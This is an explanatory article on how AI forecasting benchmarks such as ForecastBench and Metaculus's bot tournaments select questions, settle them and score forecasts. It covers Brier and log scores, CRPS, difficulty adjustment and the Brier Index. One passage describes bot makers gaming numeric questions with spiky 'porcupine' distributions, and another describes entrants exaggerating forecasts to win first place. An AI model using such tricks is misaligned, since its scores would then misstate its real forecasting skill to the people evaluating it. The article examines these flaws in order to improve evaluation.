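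Having many questions of the same kind also makes controlled comparisons easier. Schröder and colleagues varied whether a model could search the web, how they prompted it and how long before a soccer match it had to answer. Models with web search had a Brier score only 0.023 better than models without it. Search may help more on other kinds of questions, because soccer results depend a lot on luck once the teams' strengths are known. For example, a single search result can settle whether a company has filed a document.

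The number of questions can grow quickly without the questions becoming more varied. Schröder and colleagues were extending the system to the major European leagues, which together play dozens of matches a week. A season of these matches might show very clearly which model forecasts soccer best, but the ranking would still be little evidence of how well the models forecast wars or inflation.

### How selection shapes the test

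Many questions on prediction platforms already have a nearly certain answer. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. These questions do little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. If an event priced at 97% happens, a forecaster who said 97% has a Brier score of 0.0009 and one who said 90% has 0.01, a difference of less than 0.01. On a more uncertain question, forecasts of 60% and 40% would score 0.16 and 0.36 if the event happened, a difference of 0.20.

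Easy questions also make every forecaster's average score look better. Market prices scored about 0.077 on ForecastBench's resolved market questions and 0.176 in the study by Tao and colleagues, which filtered out near-certain questions. The two studies used different platforms and subjects, but much of the gap probably comes from the filter. An AI system that scored 0.12 would be well behind the market on the first test and well ahead of it on the second.

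Filters also have a drawback, because they remove the cases where the crowd is confident and wrong. A forecast that gives a 20% chance to something traders have almost ruled out may be the most useful of all. A test without such questions can neither reward that forecast nor penalize false alarms.

The mix of questions can also affect comparisons between forecasters. Dominus found that, across all ForecastBench entrants, results relative to the market price were better by 0.035 on the least certain questions than on the most certain ones. That is about twice the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the price, so a different mix could in principle create or erase such a lead. But the mix seems to have made little difference to the superforecasters. The effect was only 0.013 among the strongest entrants, and the superforecasters' lead barely changed when Dominus adjusted for the questions they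 got.

FutureEval's questions have become less predictable in one respect. In the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, according to Metaculus, compared with 67% in spring 2026. A bot whose forecast for every question was the season's share of Yes resolutions would therefore have scored 0.16 in 2025 and 0.22 in 2026, with no difference in ability.

The mix of question types also affects the results. In that 2025 season, the Pros led the bot team by 20 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head scale, where zero is a tie. They led by about 15 points on yes-or-no questions and by 33 on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus had used only yes-or-no questions in 2024, and it suggested that the new types might explain why the bots seemed to fall further behind in 2025. By spring 2026, Metaculus found the bots 3.5 points ahead on numeric questions but still behind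 on the other types. Those results rest on few questions, including only nine for multiple choice, so they are weak evidence about which types suit bots best. They do show that an organizer could change the size of the gap, and perhaps who is ahead, by changing the mix.

Organizers also prefer questions that resolve soon. FutureEval's questions must resolve by the end of a season or shortly afterward. On ForecastBench, a system appears on the preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it enters. Early rankings therefore depend on the one-week forecasts, the only ones that can have come due by then. The market questions have a similar bias because the quick ones resolve first. Of the 90 that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later.

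Finally, a question usually has to interest the public before anyone puts it on a platform. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus offer only a small sample of general-interest questions. ForecastBench narrows the selection further by favoring active markets, which cover what people most want to bet on. A company deciding whether to build a factory would want to know whether its main supplier will deliver on time, but that question is unlikely to be on any platform. ForecastBench's dataset questions do cover topics few people would bet on, such as riots in the Philippines, but only where somebody already publishes the figures.

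### How settlement goes wrong

When a question is too ambiguous to settle, the organizer can annul it, and nobody receives a score for it. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, or about 9%. It annulled only one of the 100 questions that the Pros also answered, but 29 of the 227 that went only to bots. Metaculus had chosen the Pros' questions at random, and chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. Perhaps its staff took more care with questions that ten paid experts were going to read, or the Pros' discussion exposed problems early enough to fix them.

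Annulling a bad question is safer than guessing the answer, but it can still bias a test. Events with messy or disputed outcomes are more likely to be dropped from the results, and they may also be the hardest to forecast. The organizer also decides after seeing what happened, so a fair procedure needs rules that don't depend on who would benefit.

A wrong answer is worse than no answer, particularly when two teams are close. Metaculus compares the bots with the Pros on a yes-or-no question by taking the probability each team gave to the recorded outcome and calculating

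100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the bots give an event 90% and the Pros give it 95%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.90/0.95), or about −5. If somebody mistakenly records that it did not happen, the bots score 100 × ln(0.10/0.05), or about +69. That single mistake would move the average over 99 shared questions by about 0.75 points. The Pros' lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in the summer, so one or two such errors could have changed which team came out ahead.

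Clear wording does not remove this risk, because the source of the answer can change. ForecastBench settles dataset questions with the latest available figures, and publishers sometimes revise their statistics. If the question is whether a number will rise by at least 10% and the first reported rise is 10.2%, a small correction can turn a Yes into a No. ForecastBench settles market questions by the platform's decision, so it repeats any mistake the platform makes. Alexander also accuses people on prediction markets of gaming the resolution criteria, in which case a forecaster may predict the event correctly and still lose on a technicality.

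In the second quarter of 2025, many bots shared code that misread multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus had to relaunch eight questions. If nobody had noticed, the scores on those questions would have partly reflected a programming error. That same quarter, Metaculus gave the Pros 100 questions but could use only 93 to compare them with the bots, because it annulled four and had problems matching the Pro and bot versions of three more.

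In spring 2026, some bot makers found a way to raise their scores without forecasting any better. Metaculus had set up a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month to allow any value between 0 and 150, including fractions such as 62.4. A person answering on the website draws a smooth curve, which puts some probability on fractions of an aircraft. A bot submits its numbers directly, so its maker could move all the probability from the fractions to the whole numbers. Metaculus calls the resulting spiky graph a "porcupine distribution". Since the answer had to be a whole number, the bot scored higher than a person with the same opinion about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver.

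Once Metaculus discovered such questions, it converted them to a format that accepts only whole numbers. Another technical rule favors bots. The system rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, so a bot that makes a wildly wrong forecast may get no score instead of a terrible one. The website also stops people from entering such forecasts, but a person who sees the warning can correct the mistake.

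## How a single forecast is scored

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they put on whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but someone who says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% scores 0.80.

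Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives them a worse expected score.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the forecaster expects

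p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the reported probability q. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting p, the probability they believe, which makes the score strictly proper.

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% to every question.

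By the same algebra, if the true probability is p, an honest but mistaken forecast of q worsens the expected score by (q − p)², as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. An error of 10 percentage points worsens it by 0.01, whether the true probability is 50% or 15%.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for all others, so higher is better. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and states q expects a score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at the peak, where q = p, so the log score is also strictly proper.

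The two rules differ most on confident forecasts that turn out wrong:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

On the Brier score, the three failed forecasts are almost equally bad, because the penalty can't exceed 1. On the log score, each extra nine in the probability adds another 2.3 to the penalty, and a failed forecast of 100% scores minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. Metaculus prevents infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

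The log score is also much more sensitive to small errors about rare events. Under the Brier score, saying 2% when the true probability is 1% adds the same expected penalty as saying 51% when it is 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds about 16 times as much as the second. That seems right if the event is a disaster, since 2% is double the true risk and 51% is only slightly above it. Metaculus cites its interest in rare but consequential events as a reason for using log scores.

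Paleka and colleagues show how little the Brier score rewards skill at rare events. Suppose a tournament has 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but lowers the average score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, does clearly better, averaging about 0.10. On the log score they would nearly tie, at −0.35 and −0.34, if the second forecaster's coin-flip forecasts were well calibrated at about 82% and 18%.

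One wrongly settled question can ruin a log score. Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect of organizers recording a fixed share of outcomes wrongly, assuming the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If 2% of outcomes are wrong, a forecaster who knows every true probability would score better by never going below about 4% or above about 96%. The rule is still proper, because it rewards accurate forecasts of what the organizer will record, and an event that is certain to happen has only a 98% chance of being recorded as a Yes.

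With more than two options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all of them. Oddly, this can give a better score to someone who gave the actual outcome a lower probability. In MacKay's example, one person gives Brazil a 50% chance of beating Ghana, with 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins, and the first person gets the better Brier score because the second put so much on a draw. The log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, so the second person does better on it.

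Karger and colleagues chose the Brier score for ForecastBench, and Tao and colleagues used it for their prediction-market questions. The US intelligence agencies' tournament of 2011 to 2015 also used it. Forecasters could update every day, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, explain that the organizers averaged the daily scores within each question before averaging across questions. Otherwise the questions that stayed open longest would have dominated the average. Metaculus instead bases all its scores on the log score, including the Peer score, which compares forecasters with one another.

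### How a proper rule can stop being proper

Even with a proper score, forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs if organizers process the scores badly. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes this problem on Good Judgment Open, which averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. Consider a one-year question about an event that has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time and will otherwise never happen. If it happens, the question closes, and the forecast from those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52. A false alarm therefore worsens the score very little, and someone who believes 10% gets the best expected score by forecasting 74%. Metaculus avoids this by always averaging up to the scheduled closing date and counting the time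 after an early resolution as zero.

ForecastBench ran into a milder version of the problem. Few people know what to make of a Brier score of 0.086, which is what the superforecasters had in early 2026 after an adjustment for question difficulty. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, therefore introduced the Brier Index:

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

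A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. The superforecasters' score of 0.086 converts to an index of 70.6%, which does not mean that they got 70.6% of the questions right.

Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score it is based on. A reader objected, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the distance between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely therefore expects an index of 58% if they forecast 70%, but 70% if they forecast 100%. This flaw does not affect the ForecastBench ranking, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting the average to the index, which leaves everyone in the same order.

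### Forecasts of a number

On a numeric question, a forecaster submits a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely different values are. The log score uses the curve's height, or density, at the true value. The area under the curve is always 1, so a forecaster can raise the curve in one place only by lowering it elsewhere.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead treats the question as a series of yes-or-no questions. A forecast of the gasoline price implies a probability that the price will be at most $3.90, another that it will be at most $3.91, and so on. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all these thresholds:

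CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − o(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the stated probability that the value will be at most x, and o(x) is 1 if the value turns out to be at most x and 0 otherwise. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score at every threshold by reporting the probabilities they believe, so doing this also gives them the best expected total. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the units of the question, such as dollars.

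The average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 was about $4.10. Suppose a question allowed answers from $3.50 to $4.50, and four forecasters each spread their probability evenly over some part of that range:

| Range of the forecast | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50 to $4.50 | 0 | $0.09 |
| $4.00 to $4.20 | 1.6 | $0.02 |
| $3.80 to $4.00 | −4.6 | $0.17 |
| $3.50 to $3.70 | −4.6 | $0.47 |

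The second forecaster was precise and right, and did best on both scores. A density can be greater than 1, so a log score on a numeric question can be positive. The last two forecasters gave the true price no chance and would have scored minus infinity, but Metaculus adds a density of 0.01 to every curve, so the lowest possible log score is ln 0.01, or −4.6.

The log score uses only the height of the forecast curve at the outcome, so unlike the CRPS, it does not distinguish a miss of 10 cents from one of 40. This is also why the spiky "porcupine" forecasts of aircraft deliveries raised scores. Under the CRPS, the spikes would have gained almost nothing, because moving probability from 62.4 aircraft to 62 barely changes the chance of staying below most thresholds.

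### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

An average Brier score does not show why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. Murphy and most later writers call it resolution.

Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions. The forecaster gives five events an 80% chance, and three of them happen. The forecaster gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them happens. The average Brier score is 0.22.

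Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which is the overall share of Yes outcomes. Here the base rate is 40%, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the score of someone who forecasts 40% on every question.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. The events given 20% happened 20% of the time, so they add no error. The events given 80% happened only 60% of the time, a squared gap of 0.04. They make up half the questions, so the calibration error is 0.02.

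Discrimination compares how often the events in each group happened with the base rate. The events happened 60% of the time in one group and 20% in the other, each 20 points from the base rate of 40%, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The three parts combine to give the score, 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22. If the forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, the calibration error would have disappeared and the score would have been 0.20.

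Someone who answered 40% to all ten questions, like the bot that always answered 33% in the spring 2026 example, would have had no calibration error but also no discrimination. Their score of 0.24 would have been worse than the overconfident forecaster's.

Paleka and colleagues use the election of a pope to show that knowing more can make a forecaster look worse calibrated. If there are 100 cardinals, giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks badly calibrated because one of the five favorites, or 20%, wins when the forecast for each was 10%. But the forecasts are much more useful, and their average Brier score is slightly better, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

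The split works best when all the questions are of one kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Merkle and Hartman point out that in a tournament on many subjects, the base rate depends partly on wording, since an organizer can ask either whether a minister will resign or whether the minister will stay. Reversing one of the questions that resolved Yes in the example would leave the Brier score at 0.22 but lower the uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.21, and the other parts would have to change too. Merkle and Hartman suggest averaging over the different ways of labeling the answers.

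Small samples cause another problem because the method groups similar forecasts together. If every forecast is different, each gets its own group, and the events in that group happen either 0% or 100% of the time. Discrimination then looks perfect and calibration looks very poor, whatever the forecaster's real ability.

### How a prize for first place undoes honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score by reporting their true probabilities, but a forecaster who wants to finish first may do better by exaggerating. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and ten questions ask about policies that the first party would certainly adopt and the second certainly would not. An honest forecaster says 50% on each question and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster who says 90% on each scores 0.01 if the first party wins and 0.81 if the second does.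 The exaggerated forecasts average 0.41, which is far worse than 0.25, but half the time they beat every honest entrant.

Switching to the log score doesn't remove the incentive to gamble. The honest forecaster scores −0.69, while the gambler scores either −0.11 or −2.30. The gambler does worse on average but still comes first half the time.

An honest forecaster cannot win if one rival gambles on a high forecast and another on a low one. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) imagine an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is the best forecaster, but Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not. A developer allowed to enter two bots could have one forecast 90% and the other 10%, then publicize the winner.

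Human contestants behave this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data science platform Kaggle. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modeled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the forecasts most likely to win a prize. MacKay instead became more cautious near the end of his mathematics department's 2010 soccer World Cup contest, because he was leading. His new probabilities turned out to be almost exactly those of the bookmakers. The runner-up had been copying the bookmakers all along, so MacKay was now very hard to overtake.

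Paleka and colleagues consider it unclear whether today's language models gamble in this way. But a ranking can reward gambling even if nobody intends it. If many bots favor different outcomes in an election, the ones that favored the actual outcome rank highest, and their scores overstate their skill. In simulations for *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) found that the winner of a large contest is less likely than people would expect to be among the best few forecasters.

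The simplest remedy is to ask many unrelated questions. If the ten questions depended on ten separate coin flips, the gambler would need to guess at least eight correctly to beat 0.25, and the chance of that is about 5%. With a hundred flips, the chance of beating 0.25 is below one in ten thousand. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with only five numeric questions, in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when misstating the spread on two questions. The gain from distorting a single question became much smaller once the contest had about ten questions.

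Adding questions doesn't help if their outcomes all depend on the same event. Organizers can give less weight to obviously linked questions, as Metaculus does, but an election or a pandemic can affect hundreds of questions that seem unrelated. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, so that no single event decides the results in more than one. A live tournament can do this only by running longer.

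Organizers can also pay everyone in proportion to their score. An extra point then earns the leader and the last entrant the same amount, and nobody gains by gambling for first place. Metaculus comes close to this in its tournaments. It pays entrants in proportion to the square of their total Peer score, and those with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. With few questions, squaring rewards risk-taking. If the other entrants' results stay the same, an even chance of 0 or 200 points earns about twice as much prize money on average as a certain 100. Entrants also want more than prize money, and an AI company may value the publicity of first place far more than its share of the pool.

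Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is a proper one that runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better. Raising one's expected score is then the only way to raise one's chance of winning. But nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. With many events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most. This picks out the best forecaster eventually, but only if the events are independent. For 100 forecasters, the original guarantee required on the order of a million events, according to Frongillo and colleagues. They propose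 a different lottery that tolerates slight exaggeration and needs far fewer events, a number that grows about as slowly with the size of the field as it would if everyone were honest. ForecastBench and FutureEval do not use lotteries and simply rank their entrants by score.

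## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A forecaster's average Brier score depends on the questions as well as the forecasts. A forecaster who knows the exact probability of every event, but is asked only about events with a 40% chance, will average about 0.24. A weaker forecaster who is asked only about events with a 5% chance, and says 15% every time, will average about 0.06. A ranking by raw Brier score would put the weaker forecaster far ahead.

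Brier scores can vary far more between questions than between forecasters. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) had seven language models answer the same 40 questions from Manifold. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. On 40 questions from ForecastBench, the shares were 77% and 3.2%. In terms of standard deviation, scores varied about 13 times as much between questions as between models in the first set, and about five times as much in the second. Seven models are too few to measure the models' share precisely, and it would be larger in a field with some very weak forecasters.

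Averaging over many questions reduces chance differences in difficulty, but it doesn't help if some forecasters consistently get or choose easier questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster ranked by average Brier score can gain by skipping uncertain questions. An accurate forecast of 20% or 80% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so someone whose average is 0.16 can expect to improve it only on questions with a probability below 20% or above 80%. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 and make their average worse, even if they knew that 50% was exactly right.

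The simplest solution is to have every forecaster answer the same questions. Karger and colleagues originally required this of ForecastBench's entrants and ranked them by raw Brier score. If a model left out a market question, they filled in the crowd's forecast, and for a missing dataset forecast they filled in 50%. They admitted that using the crowd's forecast might seem too generous, but they did not want other models to gain an advantage by copying it from the market's website. This system could not compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026, because the two had answered different questions.

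### Metaculus's Peer and head-to-head scores

Another solution is to compare forecasters within each question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses a common version of this method. It subtracts the average Brier score on a question from the forecaster's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Someone who scores 0.30 on a question where most people score 0.50 then gets credit for doing better than them.

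The Peer score does something similar with log scores. Metaculus defines it as the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of the others' ln p)

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens, their Peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. The scores on a question always add up to zero.

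If the event had been harder to foresee and the three had given it 40%, 30% and 20%, their log scores would all have been 0.69 worse, so their Peer scores would not have changed. Metaculus also has a Baseline score, which compares forecasters with chance instead of with one another. This score doesn't adjust for difficulty, so people can get good Baseline scores by answering easy questions.

However, a Peer score depends on who else took part. If a fourth person in the first example had given the event a 10% chance, the best forecaster's score would have risen from +49 to +102 with no change in their forecast. Peer scores from two tournaments with different entrants are therefore not comparable. For its continuous ranking of models, Metaculus uses a skill score with OpenAI's GPT-4o as a fixed reference point at zero, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research.

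A forecaster can have a positive Peer score and still do worse than the crowd's combined forecast. The average score for individuals is zero, and the combined forecast usually scores higher because individual errors partly cancel out.

In the bot tournaments, Metaculus uses "spot" Peer scores, which count only the forecast standing at one particular moment.

With only two entrants, "everyone else" is a single opponent, so the Peer score becomes the head-to-head score, 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the team and its opponent gave the actual outcome. The ratio p/q is therefore e^(score/100). A score of −20 means a ratio of e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, so the team's probability was about 18% lower than the opponent's. If the opponent gave the outcome 50%, the team gave it 41%. An average of −20 over many questions means the team's probability was typically about 18% lower,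 although the gap may have varied a lot between questions.

This translation works only for questions with discrete answers. On a numeric question, the score compares the heights of two curves, and those heights are not probabilities. Metaculus also seems to halve the difference. It limits a curve's height to between 0.01 and about 35, which would allow scores of up to 816, but it gives the maximum as 408.

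The 18% is only a rough guide to the second quarter of 2025, because the bots' average of −20 that season included numeric questions. On yes-or-no questions alone, they scored −14.8, which means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability 14% lower than the Pros did. On multiple-choice questions, they scored −32.9, which means 28% lower. The overall scores of −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer correspond to differences of about 1% and 0.3%.

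The average depends on the margin of each win, so it doesn't show which team won more often. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the teams finished nearly level. If one team gives an outcome 99.9% and the other gives it 0.1%, the difference is 691 points, the largest possible on a yes-or-no question. Over 99 questions, that one question would move the average by 7 points, more than five times the Pros' lead that spring.

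### Why rankings use the sum of scores

Metaculus ranks the bots in a tournament by the sum of their Peer scores, and a bot gets zero for any question it skips. Bots that answer few questions can get a high average by luck. In spring 2026, futuresearch answered 51 of the 297 questions and winstonBot answered 137. Their averages would have put both bots in the top five, but they finished 41st and 21st. Using the sum also encourages bots to answer more questions, which makes it easier to tell how good they are.

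A bot's total score depends on how many questions it answers as well as how well it forecasts. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points per question, more than the bots in third and fourth place, which averaged 16.9 and 16.0. It came fifth because it answered only about 228 questions. A bot can also miss questions because of technical failures unrelated to its forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a bot that lost about 150 points by missing ten questions.

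Because the average Peer score is zero, skipping questions tends to lower the total only for bots that usually score above average. A bot that usually scores below average can raise its total by skipping. The sum of Peer scores is a sensible basis for awarding prizes, but a bot's average score and the number of questions it answered are better evidence of how well it forecasts.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

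Metaculus entrants mostly answer the same questions in the same season. ForecastBench, however, has to compare models that entered years apart, and also compare them with superforecasters who answered only once, in July 2024. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues therefore introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from every score on that question.

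For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty from the scores of many forecasters with a method called two-way fixed effects. It treats each score as a sum:

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The program finds the forecaster and question effects that best fit all the scores together. Exam designers use a related method, item response theory, to compare students who took different tests. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) lists item response theory among the more complex corrections forecasting researchers use.

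An invented example shows how this works. An older model answers two sets of questions, the superforecasters answer only the first, and a newer model answers only the second:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.12 | – |
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Newer model | – | 0.09 |

The newer model's raw score is 0.03 better than the superforecasters', but it answered the second set of questions and they answered the first. The older model answered both sets and scored 0.05 better on the second, which suggests that those questions were easier. The newer model would probably have scored about 0.14 on the first set, 0.02 worse than the superforecasters.

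This assumes that the older model was equally good both times, but Zhang and Stadie found that a model's forecasts get worse as its background knowledge goes out of date. If outdated knowledge worsened the older model's score on the second set by 0.02, an up-to-date version would have scored 0.08. The second set was then easier by 0.07, and the superforecasters are ahead by 0.04. Outdated models make recent questions look harder than they are, which makes newer models look better than they are. ForecastBench therefore excludes a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. This only limits the problem, since Zhang and Stadie found clear declines within months.

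Removing old models makes it harder to compare early and recent forecasters, because those models connect the early questions to the recent ones. Bastani and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters. The two could be compared only through models that shared questions with both, or through a chain of models with overlapping questions. Every extra link in the chain adds some error. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute warned that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time".

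Each market question comes with its own crowd forecast, so it doesn't need such a chain. ForecastBench measures the question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a Brier score of 0.36 and an adjusted score of 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market, and a forecaster who submitted that day's price would get zero.

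These difficulties stay fixed once a question resolves, whichever models enter later. Dominus compared ForecastBench's files over five days in August 2026 and found that none of the 2,987 market questions had changed in difficulty on the main leaderboard. On a separate leaderboard for models without tools, which used two-way fixed effects for market questions too, all 2,987 had changed. Using the market price to measure difficulty assumes that markets forecast about equally well over time. If they become more accurate, later forecasters will face a harder standard.

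The adjustment also assumes that a question harder for the market is harder for everyone by the same amount. Dominus found that when the market's Brier score was higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067. ForecastBench still subtracts the full 0.10, so an average forecaster's adjusted score improves by about 0.033 on the harder question. This hardly affects the superforecasters' result.

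ForecastBench averages the results on market and dataset questions separately and gives the two averages equal weight. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market forecasts had resolved, compared with 521 of their dataset forecasts. Each market question therefore counted about nine times as much as each dataset question in their overall score.

ForecastBench has tightened its rules for missing forecasts. A model must now answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and ForecastBench enters a forecast of 50% for any question the model skips, including market questions. These substitute forecasts can still affect a close ranking. If a model that normally averages 0.10 skips 5% of the questions, each skipped question scores 0.25, and the model's average worsens by 0.0075.

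The Forecasting Research Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters, whose true skill it knew because it had created them. According to Dominus, it measured how closely the ranking from each scoring method matched the true ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Scoring method | Correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
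| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier Skill Score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

The Brier Skill Score measures improvement over a reference forecast. The simulation is good evidence that some correction is much better than none, but weaker evidence about how much error remains on the real leaderboard, because it includes only the complications its designers thought of. The simulation also doesn't show that Metaculus should stop using Peer scores. The main weakness of Peer scores is that they depend on who else took part, which matters less when everyone competes in the same season.

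### Why the Brier Index drifts

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published its results as the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues introduced. The index uses the square root of the score, but an adjusted score can be negative, and a negative number has no real square root. ForecastBench therefore first adds an anchor, the average difficulty of all the questions, which puts the adjusted scores back on the scale of ordinary Brier scores.

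On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Their adjusted score was the difference, −0.0173. In August 2026 the anchor for market questions was 0.0769, so the calculation was

−0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596

1 − √0.0596 = 0.756, or 75.6%

In April, the superforecasters' index on market questions had been 80.3%. They had not made any new forecasts since then, and their adjusted score was practically the same. Dominus found that the anchor had risen by 36.9%, because market prices had been less accurate on the questions that resolved in the meantime:

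| | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Anchor | 0.0562 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0389 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3% | 75.6% |

Comparing index values from different dates can give the wrong ranking. In August, a system from Cassi AI had an index of 76.6% on market questions. That looks worse than the superforecasters' 80.3% in April, but the system would have had 81.5% with April's anchor. The best AI system in April had 75.8%, which looks slightly better than the superforecasters' 75.6% in August but was well below their 80.3% in April.

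The gap between two forecasters' index scores can change even when their adjusted scores stay the same. The superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 4.0 index points in April to 3.3 in August. The square root magnifies differences between low Brier scores more than differences between high ones, so index scores move closer together when the anchor rises.

Converting the index back into a Brier score does not solve this. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, converted the market results to about 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. It concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's anchor, the same adjusted scores would have given about 0.060 and 0.079. The difference would still have been about 0.02, but the AI's error would have been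 only a third larger.

The leaderboard's downloadable history also switches metrics without changing its column names. It contains Brier scores, where lower is better, until March 4, 2026, and index values, where higher is better, after that.

Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score. On market questions, this score changes only when more of a forecaster's own questions resolve. On dataset questions, it can also change because new forecasts from other models can alter the estimated difficulty of old questions.

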